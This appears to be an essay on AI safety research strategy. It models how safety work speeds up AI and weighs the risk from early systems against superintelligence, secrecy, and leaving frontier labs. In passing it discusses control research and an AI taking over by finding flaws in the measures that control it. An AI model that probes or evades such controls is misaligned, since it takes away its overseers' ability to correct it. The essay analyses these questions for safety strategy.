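A reader who wanted more numbers in Wentworth's essay against control research made some up. The reader set p1 at 10% and p2 at 99%, which gives a 0.9% chance of surviving both stages. The reader then assumed that another billion dollars for control research would cut p1 to 5%, and that another billion for aligning superintelligence would cut p2 to 98%. Each change roughly doubles the odds of surviving its stage, from 9:1 to 19:1 for the first and from 1:99 to 2:98 for the second.

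Halving the early risk raises the chance of survival from 0.9% to 0.95%, a gain of 0.05 percentage points. The change in the later risk raises it from 0.9% to 1.8%, a gain of 0.9 points. The reader still disagreed with Wentworth, arguing that with so much at stake, both kinds of research are worth billions of dollars. That follows if there is enough money for both, but a researcher who can work on only one would do 18 times as much good by working on the later stage.

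The reader assumed that both problems are equally tractable and neglected, but much of the disagreement between Wentworth and Shlegeris is about whether they are. The calculation also counts only the money each project uses and leaves out any harm from bringing AI forward.

### Adding lost time

An illustration with invented numbers can include that cost. Suppose a project lowers the early risk by d1 and the later risk by d2, but brings powerful AI forward by t months. Each lost month raises the early risk by h1 and the later risk by h2. For small changes,

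change in survival = (1 − p2)(d1 − h1 × t) + (1 − p1)(d2 − h2 × t)

The first part is the change in early risk, which counts only if people survive the later stage. The second is the change in later risk, which counts only if they survive the early stage.

| | Early-risk case | Superintelligence case |
|---|---|---|
| Early risk (p1) | 20% | 2% |
| Later risk (p2) | 5% | 50% |
| Early risk the project removes (d1) | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |
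| Later risk the project removes (d2) | 0 | 0 |
| Early risk added by each lost month (h1) | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |
| Later risk added by each lost month (h2) | 0.05 points | 0.5 points |
| Longest speed-up that does no net harm | 3.5 months | 1.5 days |

In both cases the project removes a fortieth of the early risk and none of the later risk. If the danger lies in early systems, the project is worthwhile unless it brings AI forward by more than three and a half months, but if the danger lies in superintelligence, a speedup of two days is enough to outweigh the benefit.

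Suppose the project speeds up AI by half a month. It raises the chance of survival by 0.41 points in the early-risk case and lowers it by 0.22 points in the superintelligence case. The project is then worth doing if the early-risk case has a probability above 0.22 ÷ (0.41 + 0.22), or about 35%.

| Speed-up | Change in survival, early-risk case | Change in survival, superintelligence case | Probability of the early-risk case needed |
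|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | +0.46 points | −0.02 points | 5% |
| 1 week | +0.44 points | −0.10 points | 18% |
| Half a month | +0.41 points | −0.22 points | 35% |
| 1 month | +0.34 points | −0.47 points | 58% |
| 2 months | +0.21 points | −0.97 points | 82% |

Two people can agree that superintelligence is the more likely source of catastrophe but disagree about whether a project is worthwhile, because they expect it to speed up AI by different amounts. At a 40% probability for the early-risk case, a project is worthwhile if it speeds up AI by a week but not if it does so by a month. Christiano's estimate of a one-to-four-week speed-up for ChatGPT covers nearly that whole range.

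Thinking that both stages are dangerous is different from being unsure which one is. Suppose the early risk is 20% and the later risk is 50%, and the project removes 0.5 points of early risk. Each lost month adds 0.1 points to the early risk and 0.5 to the later one. The project breaks even if it loses about 17 days. Its benefit is smaller than in the early-risk case because anyone it saves from the first catastrophe still has a 50% chance of dying in the second.

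### If the research also helps with superintelligence

The superintelligence case assumes that the project does not reduce the later risk, but even a small reduction would reverse the result. With a speed-up of half a month, the project breaks even if it lowers the later risk from 50% to about 49.8%.

| Later risk the project removes (d2) | Change in survival with a half-month speed-up | Longest speed-up that does no net harm |
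|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 points | 1.5 days |
| 0.1 points | −0.12 points | 8 days |
| 0.25 points | +0.02 points | 17 days |
| 0.5 points | +0.27 points | 32 days |

The project removes 2.5% of the risk from early systems. To break even, it has to remove only about 0.45% of the risk from superintelligence, which is about a fifth of that percentage. Carlsmith's plan could achieve this if trustworthy early systems went on to do good alignment research. People who reject the project have to believe that it is unlikely to reduce the risk from superintelligence by even this much.

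The project might also add 0.1 points to the later risk, if a method that works on early systems persuades leaders that a superintelligence is safe when it isn't. It would then not be worthwhile in the superintelligence case, however small the speed-up. With a speed-up of half a month, the early-risk case would need a probability of 44% instead of 35% for the project to be worthwhile.

A project can also raise the early risk. In the late-2026 debate about making models better at skills that safety research needs, one participant was not very worried about general ability, which companies already pursue as hard as they can, but worried more about skills that would help an AI take over, such as finding flaws in the measures meant to control it. Few other people train models in those skills, so safety researchers could make a large difference by accident. B would not show this, because it measures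 only how fast AI advances.

### How large a speed-up is realistic

The size of t is the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress. This lead need not grow, even when the investment behind it compounds. In Conjecture's example of compounding, a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment that grows by 20% a year, reaching about $12 billion after ten years. But if total investment starts at $200 billion and grows at the same rate, the extra money remains 1% of the total and keeps the field about 20 days ahead.

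Conjecture also drew a graph in which a "small" early gain made the first lethal AI arrive much sooner. A critic pointed out that the gain in the graph was a third to a half of all the remaining progress. An advance that large would bring the danger much closer, but few safety projects produce one.

Based on Christiano's figures, half a month seems like a large speedup for a single project. If A and B are both 10%, it would take all safety research combined more than four years to bring AI forward by that much. A typical project has a far smaller effect on timelines, though it also removes far less than 0.5 points of risk.

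By the same figures, a year of safety research across the whole field would bring AI forward by 0.12 months. In the superintelligence case, this lowers the chance of survival by about 0.06 percentage points, so the year's work is worthwhile if it raises survival by more than that. If B is 100%, it has to raise survival by more than about 0.6 points. In the early-risk case, the thresholds are 0.016 points, or 0.16 if B is 100%. So someone who fears superintelligence can consistently support safety research as a whole while opposing a project like RLHF, whose speed-up may have been much larger than average.

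A project may also delay AI. One researcher imagined a plan with a 20% chance of delaying powerful AI by giving regulators clear evidence of danger. If success delayed it by three months, the expected delay would be 0.6 months, slightly more than a half-month speed-up. The project would then raise the chance of survival by 0.07 points even in the superintelligence case. Many experiments that expose dangerous behaviour might also delay AI, so counting only the ways they speed it up makes them look worse than they are.

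### What a month is worth

The harm of a lost month, h1 or h2, depends on how much everyone would have reduced the danger in that month. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, estimates this reduction from the AI Futures Project's judgement that the 18-month transition carries a 75% risk, which careful regulation could lower to about 40%. Gan treats the drop as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, which implies that a month of safety research makes all later systems about 8% less dangerous.

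Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance of catastrophe per month if none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A 75% probability corresponds to a total of 1.386. The value of an extra month is

m × R − w

where m is the protection gained from a month of research, R is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of spending the month with the current system. At the start of the period this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 2.9 percentage points.

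The value falls as AI improves and becomes negative after about 16 of the 18 months, because by then the current system is dangerous and little of the hazard is still ahead. This conflicts with the view that time is worth more close to the danger. But Gan also tries a version in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge becomes useless. In that version, the best time to start a year-long pause moves from the beginning to about nine months in.

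A lower starting risk makes each month less valuable, because there is less danger to remove. If the period has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, the first month is worth about 1.8 points, compared with 0.4 points if the chance is 5%.

With d2 again set to zero, the next table shows how the illustration changes for different values of a lost month. Gan's model covers one continuous period, so applying his figures to each stage separately is only a rough check.

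| Harm of a lost month | Break-even, early-risk case | Break-even, superintelligence case | Probability of the early-risk case needed for a half-month speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 3.5 months | 1.5 days | 35% |
| Work is on course to cut the early risk from 20% to 10% in two years | 1.1 months | 1.5 days | 46% |
| The same work has to fit into one year | 17 days | 1.5 days | 79% |
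| Each lost year adds 2.5 points to the later risk | 3.5 months | 3.6 days | 16% |
| Gan's figures, applied to each stage | 8 days | 6 hours | No probability is enough |

With Gan's figures, a half-month speed-up does net harm wherever the danger lies. But he values each month highly because he assumes that safety research is highly productive, and if it is, a project might remove much more than the 0.5 points assumed here. Increasing the harm of a lost month without changing the project's benefit is the same as choosing a higher C. The net effect depends on how the project compares with everything else people would have done in the lost time.

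The result also depends on how much time is available. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks plans by how much time political support would provide for safety work. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years, and the US government might secure one to three years. A leading AI company that has to rely on its own lead over competitors might have two to nine months. A project that uses up one month takes less than 1% of the ten years, but 11% to 50% of the company's time.

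The same month can also affect the two stages differently. The AI Futures Project expects that starting to restrict AI development earlier would add a good deal of time before AI can fully automate coding, but less time to the period after that. The group writes that whether this is an improvement depends on the capability levels where the risk is concentrated. Its members disagreed about whether aggressive restrictions would already be clearly good in August 2026.

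### Which inputs anyone has measured

A is the only input that anyone has come close to measuring directly. Anthropic estimated that safety accounted for about 6% of its research computing power during one week of 2026, which is within Christiano's range of 1–10%. However, the estimate relied on approximate labels, and it describes computing power at one company, not the share of researchers worldwide.

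Nobody has measured B for the field, and testing a method's effect on one model can't determine it. Christiano's 10%, the two estimates of 20%, and the higher values he attributed to other people are all assumptions.

The probabilities of catastrophe are judgements too, and they vary widely. Gan reports that Greenblatt also puts the probability at 75% if the transition is rapid and almost no effort goes into safety. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, and surveys have found medians of 5–10%. These figures cover different events and periods. The two-stage calculation needs separate estimates for early systems and superintelligence, which few forecasters give.

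The largest gap is in the effects of research and delay. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard, so d1, d2, h1 and h2 all have to come from judgement. Under one of the AI Futures Project's proposals, independent assessors with access to each company would regularly estimate the existential risk from its operations, and regulators could require the company to keep that risk below, for example, 1% a month. Comparing the estimates from before and after a safety project would show roughly how much early risk the project removed. The later risk would be harder to estimate, because the assessors would have no superintelligence to examine.

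## Ways to limit the speed-up and what they cost

Nobody has measured most of the numbers these calculations need, so people who worry about spillover often follow simpler rules. Following any of these rules means giving up some safety work to gain time.

### Choosing projects that leave general ability unchanged

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend a strict rule to the most cautious researchers. A project passes only if it leaves general ability unchanged and improves a safety score, such as one for detecting behaviour secretly planted in a model. Researchers can check this by testing the model before and after the change.

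The outcome of the check depends on which tests count as general ability. RLHF is the best-known case of spillover, but it lowered InstructGPT's scores on several standard tests, so it would have passed a check that used those tests and failed one that tested following instructions. The check is also useless for research that doesn't change a model, such as the discovery of induction heads, whose spillover came later through H3 and Hyena.

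Christiano objected that the rule would hold back safety research too much. He guessed that avoiding 30% of safety topics is at least two to four times as bad as cutting all safety work by the same proportion, because research has diminishing returns and people crowded into fewer topics get in each other's way.

A simple model shows where such a penalty could come from. Suppose there are ten equally useful topics, and progress on each rises with the square root of the number of people working on it. Removing 30% of the staff from every topic loses only 16% of the progress, because the last people to join a topic add the least. Abandoning three topics and losing their staff loses 30%. If those researchers move to the other seven topics instead, the loss is again 16%, but the field still employs as many people as before. The penalty could be larger if results in one topic help with the others.

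If Christiano's estimates of this penalty and of spillover are both roughly right, the rule gives up far more than it gains. It looks better to someone who fears superintelligence and thinks the abandoned topics would have contributed almost nothing to surviving it. Someone who fears early transformative AI would give up some of the most useful experiments by following it. Christiano was willing to use spillover to choose between otherwise equally good projects, which sacrifices almost nothing on either view.

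### Keeping some results private

Secrecy lets researchers do a project without sharing the results with everyone who builds AI. In 2023 Soares proposed it for interpretability, with researchers from different organisations forming a network, sharing results freely inside it, and committing not to use them to advance capabilities. He thought the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve AI, and that secrecy would slow the field's growth. But he expected that if interpretability ever became good enough to matter for safety, it would produce serious capability gains first, and researchers would need to go private before then. He thought it was much more important to stop people publishing direct capability research.

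Two interpretability researchers who consulted colleagues that year preferred to decide how to publish each result case by case, weighing how much it helps alignment against how much it helps capabilities. They would share results that could greatly improve AI with a few trusted people and organisations first, and publish the rest openly. They warned that a run of harmless publications should not reassure anyone, because a few decisions will probably account for most of the effect.

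These criteria are hardest to apply to the most important results. One of the colleagues thought that proper alignment might require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, and expected that such understanding would also bring massive capability gains. Two others, Neel Nanda and Stephen Casper, thought that a researcher whose result would be too dangerous to publish should usually have worked on something else. Nanda added that newcomers worry about this far too much, since a first project is unlikely to produce good research, let alone an accidental breakthrough.

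Anthropic also decided case by case. Chris Olah, who worked on interpretability there, said in 2023 that the company considered no research area automatically safe to publish. It weighed each release's expected safety benefit against the risk of acceleration, and had a formal review procedure for difficult cases. He thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company regarded as safe, so outsiders could not judge how strict it was. Such a review can keep a finding from competitors, but unlike under Soares's proposal, the company's own capability researchers may still use it.

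The Machine Intelligence Research Institute went much further in 2018, when it decided to keep most new results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, a 2023 essay against this kind of caution, quotes someone involved who later concluded that the institute "should have shared more". According to this person, the institute had feared that its leaders' way of thinking would spread through other safety researchers to OpenAI and speed up capabilities there, but it hadn't had enough evidence for that fear.

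The essay argues that fear of shortening timelines keeps people who care about AI risk from pursuing promising topics, sharing results and working at AI companies. Working out how to build an aligned general AI requires learning a good deal about building general AI, so researchers who avoid everything relevant to capabilities may also avoid everything that could work. If safety researchers hide their results from the people building powerful systems, those people will build the systems without using those results.

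The essay doesn't estimate how much time this caution has gained, and it leaves readers to decide whether the caution was worthwhile. It also gives little evidence that useful work has been lost. The institute's secrecy is a real case, but most of the other examples are of people recommending caution. They don't show how many researchers followed the advice or what those researchers would otherwise have discovered.

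One commenter accepted many of the drawbacks but thought they were a reason to judge each case separately. The commenter argued that silence is clearly better for some results. If people can't build general AI without discovering a certain idea, someone else will eventually publish it, so a safety researcher can develop its implications privately until then and discuss them openly afterwards. The essay's author replied that frightened people see uncertain harms as more likely than equally uncertain benefits, and that most would do more good if they stopped thinking about timelines. But ignoring timelines means assuming that lost time doesn't matter.

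Secrecy probably does the most harm when the research produces tools, since tools improve as many people use, criticise and repair them. One participant in the 2023 debate would have accepted capabilities being six months further ahead after five years if everyone could by then look inside their models fairly easily. With the invented figures from the two-stage example, such tools would have to remove about 0.85 percentage points of early risk in the early-risk case to make up for six lost months, and about 3 points of later risk in the superintelligence case. Open publication is therefore much easier to justify for someone who is mainly worried about early systems.

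### Publishing research without launching a product

Another rule is to study a new system without releasing it, as Christiano credited Anthropic with doing before ChatGPT. Researchers can still experiment on a strong model and publish what they learn. But the company forgoes revenue and publicity, and it doesn't find out what millions of users would have done with the model. Users, for example, exposed how badly Microsoft had trained Sydney.

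Soares praised DeepMind for similar restraint. It had generated much of the excitement about general AI between about 2013 and 2016, then promoted its results less, probably on purpose and with some loss of position in the race. But one company's restraint delays the excitement only until another company launches a product, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT despite Anthropic's restraint.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells some of the world's most capable models, wrote in 2026 that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that risk prevention could keep up. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) responds that the leading companies have expressed alarm since 2023 while speeding up, and that they released still stronger models after agreeing on the need for restraint. These releases are awkward for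 Amodei, but they don't settle whether the companies are slowing down. The companies may have finished training those models before his statement, and even slower progress would still break records. They have also reportedly slowed some reinforcement learning, which is a sign of restraint.

Holding back a launch also achieves less than it did in 2022, when an unreleased model attracted no investment and did little to speed up research. Companies now use their models to help build the next ones, so an unreleased model can bring powerful AI closer, and it can do so out of public view. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He doubts that governments will restrain AI while outsiders can't see what the companies are doing, and he wants companies to disclose how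 fast capabilities are improving and report serious incidents. They could do both without publishing their training methods.

For someone who fears early transformative AI, this rule used to be the way to gain time with the least loss of research. To gain time now, it must also limit internal use, which would slow the safety work that AI helps with.

### Leaving the leading companies

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, addressed an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. Bengio (2026) argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He says each company claims it must win the race because only it would use AI morally, and he rejects that claim.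 He also doubts that governments will regulate AI in time.

Bengio acknowledges that staff have far more information and resources than outsiders, but he thinks non-profits could make better use of the same people. His own non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build AI that does not scheme and respects human safety instructions. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, but he writes that it lacks time and people. Researchers who move there could still produce spillover, since LawZero is building AI too, but they would not be working for shareholders who want a product.

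His letter followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces Coxon's statement, which says he had spent three years on pretraining research at the two companies. His departure therefore removed work that directly advanced capabilities. If Christiano's guess about the accidental speed-up from safety research is right, a safety researcher who leaves for an unrelated job makes a worse trade, giving up a whole career of safety research to prevent a small speed-up.

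Halberstadt (2026) argues in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* that refusing a job at a company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind slows nobody down, because these companies have no shortage of talented applicants. Halberstadt expects the replacement to be just as able but less worried about extinction, and to put more effort into releasing the current model than into work that might apply to stronger ones. Halberstadt also expects insiders to have more influence than outsiders, especially if several resign together over a limit they announced in advance.

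A commenter pointed out that if the replacement would be just as good, the person who stays away can do something else. The commenter didn't think the premise was true, because some alignment jobs stay empty or go to weaker candidates, but still thought that staff at METR and Encode, an advocacy group, probably reduced risk more per person than most company alignment teams. Halberstadt replied that his advice was for people whose alternative was an ordinary software job, and agreed that anyone with a more useful safety job should keep it. The replacement argument therefore does not really answer Bengio, who is offering a different safety job. It also seems to justify taking capability jobs, which Halberstadt considers a mistake, although he admits he cannot clearly explain how the two cases differ.

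In *Why I support prosaic alignment* (2026), Halberstadt gives another reason to stay. "Prosaic" here means work on current kinds of models. He doubts that this work will transfer to superintelligence, but expects it to let people use the next few generations of AI safely to solve alignment. If companies couldn't align their current models, he thinks, they would not slow down, but would find superficial fixes that seemed to work and then failed disastrously in unfamiliar situations. If he is right, leaving makes early systems more dangerous and gains no time. Bengio's advice makes more sense if safety work at companies mainly helps them ship models and most of the danger comes later.

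Resignations can also influence people who stay at the company and people outside it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning, which had not happened after earlier resignations. But *I Would Have Solved Alignment* notes that politicians take warnings about AI seriously partly because leading AI researchers make them. If everyone who was worried left the field, the remaining experts would tell governments that there was no problem. It is plausible that resignations draw support for a warning and also that departures weaken later ones. Famous researchers keep their authority for years after they leave, but students who never enter the field don't acquire it.

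In a post, the blogger Scott Alexander opposed a broader position he called SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), under which safety-minded companies, employees and countries would stop even if everyone else carried on. According to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander wants a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Without one, he thinks survival would depend largely on how seriously the companies take alignment, and persuading their most concerned staff to leave would make things worse. In a later reply, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says his second choice is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves, though he accepts that they might fail to do so.

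That fallback requires those companies to be ahead, so acceleration becomes part of the plan rather than a side effect. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this amounts to openly racing for dominance, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good side hurry to build something dangerous before their rivals do. He thinks a sound strategy should still work well if everyone adopts it, and that this one doesn't meet that test. Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that people should prepare for a world without a global pause, but expects reasonable calls to stop would probably help in that world too.

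*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends an option between racing and giving up, in which one company stops capability research, moves those researchers to alignment and products, and resumes training if its rivals don't follow. The company would define the pause to fit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else. It would lose some of its lead but keep its safety researchers and their access to strong models, so the plan should appeal both to people who fear early transformative AI and to those who fear superintelligence. The company would still have to judge whether its rivals were following, and Irving points out that companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence.
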